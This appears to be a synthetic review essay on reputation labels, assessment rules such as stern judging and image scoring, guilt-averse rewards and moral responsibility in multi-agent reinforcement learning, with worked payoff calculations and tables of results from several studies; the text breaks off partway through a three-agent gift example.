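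Newer models than those in either study are now available, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Models have improved quickly on a related test, ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent must discover the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. Leading models scored under 1% in March, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The NormGym scores may therefore already be out of date. But ARC-AGI-3 has no other agents to watch, so progress on it is little evidence that newer models are better at learning from sanctions that others receive.

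## Reputation as information the agent acts on

Agents can also respond to a partner's past conduct by refusing to help it instead of fining it. In the simplest version, every agent has a public label, good or bad, and its partner sees the label before choosing whether to help. The label doesn't change anyone's reward directly, so it matters only once agents learn to refuse to help partners labeled bad. This learned response produces indirect reciprocity, in which agents that help others later get help from third parties. Indirect reciprocity suits large populations, where two agents may never meet again to repay each other directly.

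### Four ways to assign a label

The most studied assessment rules depend on whether the donor helped and whether the recipient's label was good. That makes four cases and 16 possible rules. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, define four of them, which give the donor these new labels:

| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
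|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

The rules differ only in how they label a donor who meets a bad recipient. Image scoring ignores the recipient's label. Under simple standing, a donor gets a bad label only by refusing to help a good recipient. Under shunning, a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad label whether or not they help. Under stern judging, that donor gets a good label only by refusing to help.

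More elaborate rules also depend on the donor's own label. The theorists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found eight combinations of a rule and a policy, the "leading eight", that keep cooperation high and that no rival policy can displace. In all eight, helping a good recipient earns a good label, refusing a good recipient earns a bad one, and a good donor that refuses a bad recipient stays good. The rules differ only in how they label a good donor that helps a bad recipient, a bad donor that helps one, and a bad donor that refuses one. Each of these three cases can earn either label, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. Stern judging and simple standing are among the eight, but image scoring and shunning are not, because they give a bad label to a good donor that refuses a bad recipient.

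### When a good name is worth its price

Suppose that agents meet in random pairs, that each chooses whether to help the other, and that everyone else is good and helps only good partners. A learner that refuses a good partner saves c now. Its label turns bad, so its next partner withholds b. If the learner helps that partner, its label is good again, so it loses b only once. Since the loss comes one meeting later, helping pays if γb > c, or

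γ > c/b

With b = 5 and c = 1, the learner's discount factor must exceed 0.2.

Geng and colleagues derive this condition for reinforcement learners and allow for labels that partners do not always see. If a partner sees the label with probability q and otherwise treats the agent as good, the condition becomes γq > c/b. With q = 0.9, γ must exceed about 0.22. If partners see labels less than 20% of the time, no discount factor is high enough.

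Geng and colleagues obtain the version with q for image scoring, assuming that exploration is rare and that agents always refuse bad partners and learn only how to treat good ones. For the leading eight, they let agents learn how to treat both good and bad partners, and find that all eight are stable when γ > c/b, provided that partners nearly always see labels and exploration is rare. Universal defection is also stable, because a good label brings no benefit if nobody helps anyone.

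It also matters whether the learner observes its own label. Q-learning credits helping with the future benefits of a good reputation only through the estimated value of the agent's next observation. If the agent observes only its partner's label, that observation is no better after helping than after refusing, so helping looks like a loss of c. Geng and colleagues' agents observe both labels, but those in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* observe only the partner's, so they rely on the model's assumption that a gift results from the receiver's last act as a donor.

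### Why image scoring undermines itself

Suppose agent A has a good label and meets B, which has a bad label because it exploited another agent. A refuses to help. Under image scoring, this refusal turns A's label bad. Agent C then meets A, sees the bad label, refuses to help, and gets a bad label too. Neither A nor C has exploited anyone, but the next agents they meet will refuse to help them.

A learner can avoid this by helping bad partners. With γ = 0.9 and labels that everyone sees, helping instead of refusing changes its return by these amounts:

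| Rule | Good partner | Bad partner |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| Simple standing | +3.5 | −1 |
| Shunning | +3.5 | −1 |
| Stern judging | +3.5 | −5.5 |

Helping a good partner loses 1 now and preserves a good label worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 at the next meeting. Under image scoring the same calculation applies to a bad partner, so a learner has as much reason to help bad partners as good ones. Once enough agents help bad partners, a bad label has no consequences and defection again earns more than cooperation. This is why Geng and colleagues had to hold fixed how agents treat bad partners in their analysis of image scoring. They find a similar problem with tit-for-tat between two learners that meet repeatedly. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate if γ > c/b and to always defect otherwise, so two learners cannot settle on tit-for-tat.

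Under stern judging, a learner that helps a bad partner loses 1 unit of payoff and its good label. It therefore has a reason to refuse bad partners, and its refusals give others a reason to keep their own labels good.

### Mistakes and private opinions

Agents sometimes fail to help when they meant to, and observers sometimes assign the wrong label. Observers may also disagree about who is good. Suppose A refuses to help B because A thinks B is bad. Under stern judging, an observer that also thinks B is bad will label A good, but an observer that thinks B is good will label A bad. The observer that labeled A bad may then refuse to help A, and others may disagree about whether that refusal was justified.

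Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026), in *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, set out equations for how such opinions change over time. For a population in which every agent helps only those it thinks good, with a 1% chance of each kind of mistake, the equations give these long-run shares of good labels:

| Rule | Shared public labels | Private opinions |
|---|---|---|
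| Image scoring | 34% | 34% |
| Simple standing | 98% | 88% |
| Shunning | 34% | 1% |
| Stern judging | 98% | 50% |

When labels are public, image scoring and shunning both fail because they let mistakes spread from agent to agent. Under either rule, an agent that helps only good partners leaves each meeting with its partner's label. Under simple standing and stern judging, an agent that refuses to help a bad partner gets a good label, so a mistake usually disappears at the next meeting.

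Private opinions do the most damage under the strictest rules for judging donors. Under stern judging, labels are no more informative than coin flips. Simple standing is less affected, because a donor that helps someone the observer considers bad still gets a good label. Disagreement makes no difference under image scoring, because the observer looks only at what the donor did.

Gossip can restore agreement among agents' opinions. In Pires and colleagues' model, a round of gossip consists of one random agent adopting another's opinions, and disagreement shrinks by a factor of e⁻ᵀ after T rounds per agent. With one round per agent, the share of good labels under stern judging rises from 50% to about 94%. The model assumes that agents pass on their opinions honestly and already help only those they think good, so it does not show that learners would come to behave that way.

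### Why labels alone did not produce cooperation

*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Q-learners would discover how to use labels. Ten agents played 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters each, in which both partners chose whether to help. A central authority assigned labels by stern judging, with one mistake per 1,000 labels. The discount factor was 0.99, far above the threshold of 0.2 at b/c = 5.

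The agents still mostly defected. At b/c = 5, stern judging did barely better than a rule that labels everyone bad. Even at b/c = 10, cooperation reached only about 40%. Models in which agents copy their more successful peers predict 70% to 75% cooperation for ten agents at b/c = 5.

Anastassacos and colleagues give two reasons: defection is still a stable outcome, and the agents behave erratically at first. A learner gains little from a good label when its partners are erratic, but its payoff is 1 higher each time it refuses to help. As the others also learn to refuse, a good label loses whatever value it had. Labels have turned the dilemma into something like a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the others cooperate and defecting is best if they don't.

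The agents therefore have to coordinate on what the labels mean and, if no authority assigns the labels, on how to assign them. The game doesn't determine which label deserves help. If everyone helps partners labelled bad and refuses those labelled good, both actions earn a bad label under stern judging, so soon everyone has a bad label and everyone helps. This works as well as the usual meaning, but a population divided between the two meanings does badly.

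### Fixed agents and a self-play bonus

As a first remedy, Anastassacos and colleagues added fixed agents that always help good partners and refuse bad ones. At b/c = 5, cooperation rose suddenly once these agents made up 20% of the population, and the same share worked in populations of other sizes. The learners came to follow the same policy as the fixed agents, and the labels no longer took on reversed meanings. The learners did not drift into helping everyone, because helping a bad partner earns a bad label under stern judging.

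The value of a good label suggests why fixed agents need to be only 20% of the population. If a share k of an agent's partners respond to labels, an agent with a bad label loses kb on average at its next meeting, so helping is worthwhile when γkb > c. With γ = 0.99, k must exceed about 0.202. Two fixed agents in a population of ten are 2 of each learner's 9 possible partners, or 22%, which is above this threshold. Each learner that starts to respond to labels raises k for the others, which would explain why the shift is sudden.

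The second remedy was a bonus that rewards a learner for having a policy that would do well against itself. The learner imagines meeting a copy of itself with the same label, and its reward becomes

R = (1 − α) × actual payoff + α × payoff against its copy

This follows the paper's discussion, which treats α as the weight on self-play, although the printed formula swaps the two weights. If the learner would treat its copy as it treats its partner, helping instead of refusing changes its immediate reward by αb − c. With b = 5, c = 1 and α = 0.6, that is a gain of 2, compared with a loss of 1 without the bonus. The bonus does change the learner's reward, but it doesn't reward the learner for having a good reputation.

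The bonus encourages cooperation but doesn't determine what the labels mean. With α = 0.6, the learners followed policies that depend on labels almost 90% of the time, but some helped good partners while others helped bad ones, and cooperation reached at most 75%. A very high α made things worse because the payoffs from real encounters then had too little influence. The paper gives the best value as 0.8 in one place and 0.6 in another.

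The two remedies worked best together. With only 5% fixed agents and α = 0.6, cooperation reached at least 90% at b/c = 5. The fixed agents showed which label to reward, and the bonus made learners more likely to help.

Anastassacos and colleagues then removed the central authority. After each encounter, a randomly chosen agent labelled both participants, and it had to learn how to do so without any reward for its judgments. Without help, the learners defected. Making half the population fixed agents produced only 30% cooperation among the rest, but combining this with α = 0.6 brought cooperation to 80%. In about 75% of cases the agents settled on image scoring, the rule that needs the least information. Its usual weakness is that refusing a bad partner can damage an agent's own label. This mattered less here because the fixed agents always refused bad partners anyway, so a bad label still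 had consequences.

### Learners that did better

More recent results are less discouraging. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) reports preliminary experiments with 500 Q-learners that observe their own label and their partner's. Under stern judging and simple standing, the population learned to cooperate without fixed agents or a bonus, but under image scoring, shunning and a rule that labels everybody bad, it collapsed into defection.

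Early in the successful runs, agents that responded to labels competed with agents that always defected. Once enough agents responded to labels, the whole population quickly shifted to cooperation. Fewer of these agents were needed to start the shift under stern judging than under simple standing.

Whether a population learned to cooperate also depended on the details of the learning algorithm. Chiva Gil compared several versions of Q-learning and a closely related algorithm, and found that noisier updates helped, as did making an estimate's learning rate depend on how often the agent had tried that action in that situation. Work by Geng and colleagues suggests that noise can help learners move away from defection. In a stag hunt between two learners that began by defecting, those that averaged over fewer experiences before each update had noisier estimates and switched to cooperation sooner.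 In other simulations by the same group, populations that began by defecting learned to follow each of the leading eight policies. The poor results of 2021 were therefore due at least partly to how those agents learned, rather than to a general inability of learners to use labels.

Agents may also be unsure whether they face a dilemma. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, trained Q-learners with neural networks on two-player public goods games with different multiplication factors. If each player has 4 coins and the factor is 1.5, each gets 6 if both contribute, but a player that keeps its coins while the other contributes gets 7. Contributing is better whatever the other player does if the factor is 3.5, and only destroys coins if it is 0.5. The agents saw a noisy estimate of the factor, which made them cooperate less, even in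 games where cooperation was in their own interest.

Orzan and colleagues used stern judging but left labels unchanged when the factor was below 1, so that no agent got a bad label for refusing to waste coins. With these labels, agents cooperated more both in dilemmas and in games where their interests aligned. The labels had this effect without fixed agents or a bonus, perhaps because agents got early practice at cooperating in the games where it always benefits them.

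### Fairness between groups

An agent usually knows more about its partner than a reputation label. On Airbnb, for example, hosts and guests see each other's ratings and photographs, and hosts accept guests with distinctively African American names less often. *Learning Fair Cooperation* examines what happens when agents can see both a partner's label and whether the partner belongs to their own group. In the model, 90% of agents belong to one group and 10% to the other, and the groups are otherwise alike. The assessment rule may also differ within and between groups, for instance by using stern judging within groups and simple standing between them. The paper measures fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's.

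Smit and Santos first calculated which of 65,536 combinations of a rule and a policy for each group are stable. Some stable combinations have the majority cooperating while the minority defects, but if the majority always defects, no stable combination has the minority cooperating, even among themselves. The odds of meeting one's own group may explain this. If helping gives the recipient b = 5 and takes c = 1 from the helper, a minority member whose good reputation matters only to its own group can expect that reputation to bring in 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 at the next encounter, less than the 1 it gives up by helping. A majority member can expect 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

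The calculations also show that cooperation can fail under an even-handed rule, and that a biased rule doesn't always produce unfair results. Under some biased rules, the majority helps only its own members and the minority always defects. Under others, both groups can settle on policies that ignore group membership, and cooperation is then high and payoffs are nearly equal. If everyone in one group ignores group membership, the other group has no stable way to discriminate.

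The rule for encounters within a group affects the majority most, since most of its encounters are within the group. If that rule is stern judging or simple standing, cooperation can in theory stay high even with image scoring between groups. This would help where outsiders' labels are hard to find out. Cooperation collapses when groups use image scoring internally.

Smit and Santos then ran 50 simulations of each rule they tested, with 45 Q-learners in the majority and 5 in the minority. Fewer rules worked than the theory predicted, even at b/c = 10. Stern judging and its close variants came nearest to the predicted levels of both cooperation and fairness. Using stern judging within groups and image scoring between them sometimes worked. But Smit and Santos report that populations often learned to cooperate in a way that benefited only the majority, which a designer would have missed by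 checking only whether the fair outcome was stable.

Stern judging also became less reliable as the benefit of helping fell. At lower b/c ratios, success depended heavily on how many agents started with estimates that favoured helping good partners and ignoring groups. Fixed agents could have a similar effect, and Smit and Santos found that adding them supported fairness as well as cooperation.

### A central learner that chooses the rule

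In all these experiments except the one without a central authority, a designer picked the assessment rule in advance. Pires and colleagues instead train a central learner to pick the rule and to change it as the population changes. The population has 100 agents, each of which always helps, always refuses, or helps only partners labelled good. An agent sometimes copies another whose policy earns more, and occasionally switches policy at random, but does not learn from its own rewards. At each step the central learner sees a sample of encounters, chooses one of the 16 rules, and receives the population's cooperation rate as its reward. Labels are public, b is 10 and c is 1.

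This is a hard credit-assignment problem. At most one agent changes its policy after each choice of rule, so a good choice barely affects the reward at first. The central learner also observes only actions, and different policies can produce the same action. For example, an agent that helps a good partner may help everyone or only good partners. A population that mostly defects can stay that way for a long time, and a learner trained on this narrow experience forgets what to do in other situations. Training on several populations at once, each with a different starting mix, gave better results.

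Pires and colleagues tested the trained learners from every possible starting mix of policies. A learner that saw one encounter per step did about as well as choosing rules at random. With 1,000 encounters per step, it could distinguish more situations, used rules known to support cooperation more often, and guided more of the starting populations to cooperation. It could not guide populations where nearly all agents either always helped or always refused, because very few of them responded to labels.

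Even with 1,000 encounters, the central learner did worse than using stern judging or image scoring throughout. It could have chosen stern judging at every step, so it fell short because learning when to use each rule is difficult. Image scoring did moderately well here, although it failed with Chiva Gil's learners. One likely reason is that many of the starting mixes already contained plenty of agents that helped only good partners, while Chiva Gil's population had to learn to do so.

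## Reputation and guilt as part of the agent's own reward

A public label affects a learner's reward only after other agents have learned to respond to it, and in many populations they never do. A designer can instead make an agent's standing part of its reward from the start. The self-play bonus also changed agents' rewards, but it depended on how an agent would treat a copy of itself, not on what others did or thought.

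### A penalty for falling behind the group

McKee, Hughes and colleagues added standing to the reward in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*. In their version of Clean Up, five players earn a point for each apple they collect, but they can't collect any while they clean the river that the apples depend on. On top of its points, each agent receives

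−α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0)

where c measures the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. The first term penalises an agent for cleaning less than average, which McKee and colleagues interpret as an aversion to having a worse reputation than one's peers. The second penalises it for cleaning more, an aversion to letting others take advantage. They set α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, so falling behind reduces the reward about 15 times as much as getting ahead.

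This extra reward is never positive. It is zero when everyone cleans equally, including when nobody cleans. Suppose one of the five agents has a cleaning score of 5 and the others have 0, so the average is 1. With α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, the cleaner loses 4 × 0.18 = 0.72 and each of the others loses 2.7. The others can reduce their loss by cleaning, and the cleaner can reduce its loss by stopping. Scores also fade by 3% per step, so an agent that leaves the river soon falls behind again, and taking turns fits these incentives well.

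The researchers trained 120 agents in each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, each agent received the whole group's cleaning records. In the anonymous condition, each agent received information only about agents within nine squares. The researchers then tested 24 groups of five agents, without further learning. They also had 120 people play in groups of five under both conditions. In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour and the screen showed everyone's cleaning record. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike and each person saw only their own record.

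| | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | People, anonymous | People, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group score | 339 | 604 | 982 | 1,227 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 299 | 422 | 337 | 396 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Separate territories (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Agents and people changed in the same direction on all four measures, but the agents changed more. Identifiability raised the agents' group score by 78% and the people's by 25%, and it barely affected how much people took turns. The scores themselves are not comparable, because the people played longer rounds in which apples grew at a different rate. People also reported more concern about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable, averaging 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.8 when they were not.

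Agents in both conditions had the extra reward, so the comparison shows how information affects agents that already have a reason to use it. It doesn't show how agents without the extra reward would have behaved. The distinct colours may also have made it easier for human players to arrange turns or to aim the game's penalty tool at free-riders. Although the model is about reputation, its agents don't judge each other. The designers chose cleaning as the behaviour that counts, and each agent compares its own cleaning with the average.

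### Letting agents rate one another

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, leave the judging to the agents. Their method, called LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward), places 400 agents on a grid, where each plays a social dilemma with its four neighbours. Each agent rates its neighbours between 0 and 1, and its own reputation P is a running average of the ratings it receives. Its reward is

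[β + (1 − β) × P] × payoff

Here β, unrelated to the β in Clean Up, sets how much of the payoff a bad reputation can't reduce. If β is 1, reputation doesn't affect the reward.

Every agent learns one policy for playing and another for rating. After a round of play and rating, agents adjust how they play, using the multiplied reward. They then play again, and each adjusts its ratings according to how well it did with each neighbour compared with its average across neighbours. (The printed formula sums these differences, which always gives zero, so the program presumably treats each neighbour separately.) If giving defectors low ratings makes them cooperate more, the rater gets a higher payoff and learns to keep rating them low. Another term, with weight μ, penalises an agent for rating a neighbour differently from how others rate it. A small penalty increased cooperation, which was highest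 at μ = 0.2.

A low rating works much like a fine, except that the rater gives up no payoff to impose it, which removes the usual temptation to leave punishment to others. But a low rating doesn't penalize an agent whose owner left the reputation multiplier out of its reward.

Ren and colleagues tested LR2 in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. In a mild version, a lone defector gets 1.1 and a lone cooperator gets −0.1. Cooperation reached 100% with LR2 and 95% among agents that saw reputations but whose rewards didn't depend on them. In a harsher version, with payoffs of 1.3 and −0.3, cooperation still reached 98% with LR2, but the agents that only saw reputations never cooperated. Agents without reputations defected in both versions.

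Further tests set the lone cooperator's payoff at −0.33 and varied what a lone defector gets. These are the percentages of cooperation:

| | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR2, β = 0.5 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 92 |
| LR2, β = 0.6 | 82 | 55 | 33 | 15 |
| LR2, β = 0.7 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed rule: image scoring | 80 | 53 | 28 | 11 |
| Fixed rule: simple standing | 52 | 47 | 42 | 37 |
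| Fixed rule: stern judging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LR2, β = 0.6, with 10% selfish agents | 35 | 21 | 0 | 0 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that learned ratings consistently beat fixed assessment rules. The learned ratings clearly did so with β = 0.5. With β = 0.6, however, LR2 was only slightly better than image scoring, and it did worse than simple standing in the two harshest games. The method is also fragile, since replacing a tenth of the agents with ones that maximise only their own payoffs more than halved cooperation, and replacing 30% ended it. Cooperation also almost disappeared when each agent had eight neighbours instead of four.

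### Does a good reputation make exploitation worse?

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, who propose a rival method called COOPER, argue that LR2's multiplier sends the wrong signal. Take a donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, and set β to 0.5. The multiplier is then 1 for an agent with a reputation of 1, and 0.5 for an agent with a reputation of 0:

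| What happens | Payoff | Reward at reputation 1 | Reward at reputation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent helps and gets nothing back | −0.1 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| The agent receives help without giving any | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The agent helps and receives help | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The objection is based on the top row, where a partner exploits a cooperator. A cooperator with a perfect reputation loses twice as much as one with the worst reputation. Exploitation is common early in training, when most agents haven't yet learned to cooperate, so the larger loss could discourage the agents that a designer wants to encourage.

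Song and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplier enlarges gains too. This does not answer the objection within a single round, because an agent receives its partner's help whether or not it helps its partner. Refusing to help saves 0.10 at a reputation of 1 and 0.05 at a reputation of 0, so an agent with a better reputation has a stronger immediate incentive to defect.

Over many rounds, though, an agent that keeps helping also keeps its multiplier high. Suppose that an agent has as many chances to give as to receive, and that its partners help with probability p whatever its reputation. An agent that always helps, and has a reputation of 1, averages pb − c. An agent that never helps, and has a reputation of 0, averages βpb. Helping is better when

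p > c / [(1 − β)b]

which is 0.4 with these numbers. The objection is therefore right about a population that mostly defects, and wrong about one where partners help more than 40% of the time. If partners help less than 20% of the time, a cooperator's average payoff is negative, and it would lose less if its reputation were bad.

The formula also shows that the multiplier cannot work at c = 0.3, because the threshold rises to 1.2 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Song and colleagues used c = 0.3 in most of their experiments but lowered it to 0.1 for the comparison with LR2, because LR2 did poorly in harsher dilemmas. But their own reputation scale runs from −1 to 1, and a reputation of −1 would reduce the multiplier to 0. On that scale, helping could still be worthwhile at c = 0.3 if partners helped more than 60% of the time.

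Similar arithmetic helps explain why β matters so much in Ren and colleagues' results. In their harshest game, cooperators ended with an average reputation of about 0.75 and defectors with one close to 0. With those reputations, an agent whose neighbours all cooperate earns 0.90 per neighbour by cooperating and 0.82 by defecting when β = 0.6. When β = 0.7, it earns about 0.93 by cooperating and 0.96 by defecting, so it has an incentive to defect.

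In another test, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026, *The Reciprocity Gradient*) placed a single LR2 learner in a population that already followed a reputation rule. Whenever the best policy was to treat partners differently, the learner settled on the same response to everyone. They attribute this to how indirectly an act affects later rewards, since third parties first rate the act and future partners then respond to the ratings. LR2's multiplier makes reputation matter sooner, but the learner still has to work out which of its acts changed its reputation.

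### Guilt as a response to disappointing others

An agent's reputation depends on what others observe. Designers usually model guilt as depending on what the agent believes it has done to someone else, so guilt could restrain an agent even when nobody is watching. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, reduce an agent's reward by

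θ × max(0, φ − r)

where r is what the other agent received, φ is what the agent thinks the other expected to receive, and θ is its sensitivity to guilt. To calculate φ, the agent needs one belief about what the other will do and another about what the other expects it to do. Psychologists call this ability to reason about other minds theory of mind.

The experiments use the stag hunt. In one version, if both agents hunt stag, each gets 40. An agent that hunts hare gets 30 if the other hunts stag and 20 if the other also hunts hare. An agent that hunts stag alone gets 0. Without guilt, both hunting stag and both hunting hare are stable outcomes, and hare is the safer choice.

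Suppose an agent thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal, and thinks the other is just as unsure about what the agent will hunt. Then φ, the payoff the agent thinks the other expects, is the average of 40, 30, 20 and 0, or 22.5. If both hunt hare, the other gets 20, which is 2.5 less than expected, so the agent's reward is 20 − 2.5θ. If the agent hunts stag while the other hunts hare, the agent gets 0 but feels no guilt, because the other gets 30. With θ above 8, hunting stag is therefore better even against a partner that hunts hare, and mutual stag hunting is the only stable outcome left.

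Low expectations prevent this. If the agent thinks each side has a 20% chance of hunting stag, φ is only 19.2. Hunting hare together then disappoints nobody and remains stable however large θ is.

Nguyen and colleagues set θ at 200 in this game, so a φ only slightly above 20 is enough. Agents that kept updating their beliefs about the other's expectations learned to cooperate from more starting points than guilt-averse agents that didn't, especially when both agents started out unlikely to cooperate. In another test, random pairs from a group played for 5,000 rounds. Groups of guilt-averse agents earned more than groups of Pavlov agents, which become more likely to cooperate after both players make the same choice and less likely after they make different choices. Adding a single guilt-averse agent to a small group of Pavlov agents also raised the group's reward.

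The stag hunt is a fairly easy test, because guilt only has to move the pair from one stable outcome to the other. The agents were also told after every game whether the other had followed a cooperative policy. In a more realistic setting, an agent would have to infer this.

### Taking the strength of guilt from human data

Nguyen and colleagues chose θ by hand. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to derive it from an experiment in which 40 people chose between a safe payoff and a lottery while in a brain scanner. Sometimes the choice also determined a partner's payoff, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Participants regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100. A partner's bad result lowered participants' happiness more when the participants had chosen than when the partner had. Mehta and Shah estimated this difference at 1.118 and used it as the weight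 on guilt.

They then trained pairs of agents on a similar task. After choosing a lottery, an agent lost the weight times the amount by which its partner's payoff fell short of the lottery's average. People chose the safe option 48.4% of the time when a partner was affected. The agents' rates depended on the weight:

| Weight on guilt | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
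| 1.118 | 45.9% |

The weight taken from the human data gave the closest match, but there is little reason to think it measures human guilt. Although the paper calls it "neurally calibrated", Mehta and Shah used only the choices and happiness ratings, not the brain scans. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39 (p = 0.44), so the data are compatible with no guilt and with guilt many times stronger. The number also changes meaning, from points of happiness per bad result in the human data to a multiplier on points of lost payoff in the agents' reward.

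The experiment mainly shows that a larger penalty makes agents more cautious. Mehta and Shah tried no weight above 1.118, so a higher one might have matched people even better. They also trained the agents only once at each weight.

### How defectors exploit guilt

Nguyen and colleagues' formula does not adjust for how the partner behaves. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, suppose a partner never gives but has come to expect that the agent always will, and so expects 5 per round. If the agent refuses, the partner gets 0 and the agent's reward falls by 5θ, while giving would lower it by only 1. Any θ above 0.2 therefore keeps the agent giving to a partner that gives nothing back. More accurate beliefs about what the partner expects don't help, because the partner does expect the 5.

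Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, studied whether guilt can survive such partners. In their model, pairs of agents play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and agents tend to copy others that earn more. A guilt-prone agent defects in the first round, loses γ through guilt, and cooperates from then on. A more selective type feels guilty only if its partner does too, but has to spend γₛ on finding out what its partner feels. With b = 2, c = 1, γ = 1 and γₛ = 0.1, the totals over ten rounds are:

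| Type of agent | Against its own type | Against a defector | What the defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector without guilt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guilty whatever the partner feels | 8 | −10 | 18 |
| Guilty only if the partner is too | 7.9 | −1 | 0 |

Unconditional guilt worked well between two guilty agents but did very badly against a defector. In a population where anyone could meet anyone, defectors always displaced agents with unconditional guilt. Conditional guilt could spread if finding out what a partner felt took little effort, and it did best when the amount of guilt, γ, was close to c. When γ was lower, agents that felt guilty but kept defecting did better than those that reformed.

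Even conditional guilt isn't stable. When every agent has it, one that skips the check earns a payoff 0.1 higher, so unconditional guilt can spread. Defectors then exploit the unconditionally guilty agents, and conditional guilt can later displace the defectors, restarting the cycle.

Unconditional guilt did better when agents met only their neighbours in a network. Guilty agents formed clusters, where they mostly met other cooperators. In networks with a few highly connected agents, unconditional guilt became common when b was 4.

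Cimpeanu and colleagues included no agents that pretend to feel guilty, and such agents could presumably exploit conditional guilt too. Their agents also change by copying others, whereas a designer can build guilt into a learner permanently. But that learner would keep losing to defectors, so its owner would have a reason to remove the guilt.

### Can an agent with a fixed reward function deserve blame?

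A bad rating changes the value of P in an LR2 agent's reward, but blame cannot change how the reward depends on P, because the designer fixed that in advance. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a May 2026 talk for UMass Amherst's *Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, Sripada argues that agents of this kind cannot truly be morally responsible for what they do. Sripada calls an agent morally responsible if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish it.

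Sripada describes an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. It may end up with grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But if its estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will always choose cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes either, because its reward function determines what counts as success when it learns. Similarly, an agent with a bad reward function can't knowingly and competently choose to do good, and can't learn to want to do good. Sripada concludes that, intuitively, such an agent is not responsible for the bad things it does.

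The argument doesn't require the laws of nature to determine every action. It would also apply to people if they are fundamentally reinforcement learners, which Sripada considers an open empirical question.

Sripada considers several ways around the conclusion. Making the agent's world more complex would not change its aims, and adding randomness would only make the agent less predictable. An agent could learn a new reward function, but it would need a higher-level reward function to choose between the candidates, and that higher-level function would be fixed. A designer could give the agent the aim of doing whatever morality requires and let it work out the details. But another agent might start with the aim of doing whatever its selfish interests require, and moral reasoning would then not influence it.

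Another reply is that agents with different aims might converge, just as people who start with different beliefs can reach the same conclusion if they see enough evidence. Sripada answers that the reward function corresponds to the measure of accuracy used to judge beliefs during learning, rather than to the beliefs themselves, and that evidence doesn't change this measure.

A critic could accept all of this and still reject the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, judging people responsible roughly means attributing certain powers and capacities to them, and seeing their behaviour as the result of exercising these in the right way. An agent that foresees a harm, knows how to avoid it and causes it anyway has some capacities of this kind. Sripada relies on the intuition that, to be responsible, the agent must also be able to act against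 its basic aims or revise them. Philosophers who think people can be responsible for acting on values they never chose would disagree.

Another reply is that blame can be justified by its effects rather than by desert. Quigley (2024), in *Compatibilism and Truly Minimal Morality*, suggests that cooperative human society probably couldn't last if people didn't hold each other accountable. Similarly, if low ratings make LR2 agents cooperate, the group benefits whether or not any agent deserved its rating. This is compatible with Sripada's conclusion, which is about whether agents are truly responsible, not whether punishment changes what they do.

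Justifying blame by its effects also limits when blame is appropriate. Fining a program that has stopped learning is pointless unless other agents learn from the fine or somebody retrains the program. This justification does not rule out punishing an innocent agent if doing so would deter others. Designers still have a practical reason to avoid punishing innocent agents, since mistaken fines weaken deterrence.

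## Learning rules that take account of reputation

When reputation is not part of the reward, a learner has to work out which of its acts changed how others later treated it. In 2026, several groups proposed using reputation to guide how an agent learns.

### How one gift comes back through other agents

Lin and colleagues trace a small example with three agents whose networks have not yet learned anything. Each agent can give any amount from 0 to 1. A gift of 1 takes 1 from the donor and is worth 2 to the recipient, who then rates the donor between 0 and 1. The agents meet three times:

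1. A gives C 0.503, and C rates A at 0.393.
2. B sees this rating and gives A 0.559, which is worth 1.118 to A. A rates B at 0.466.
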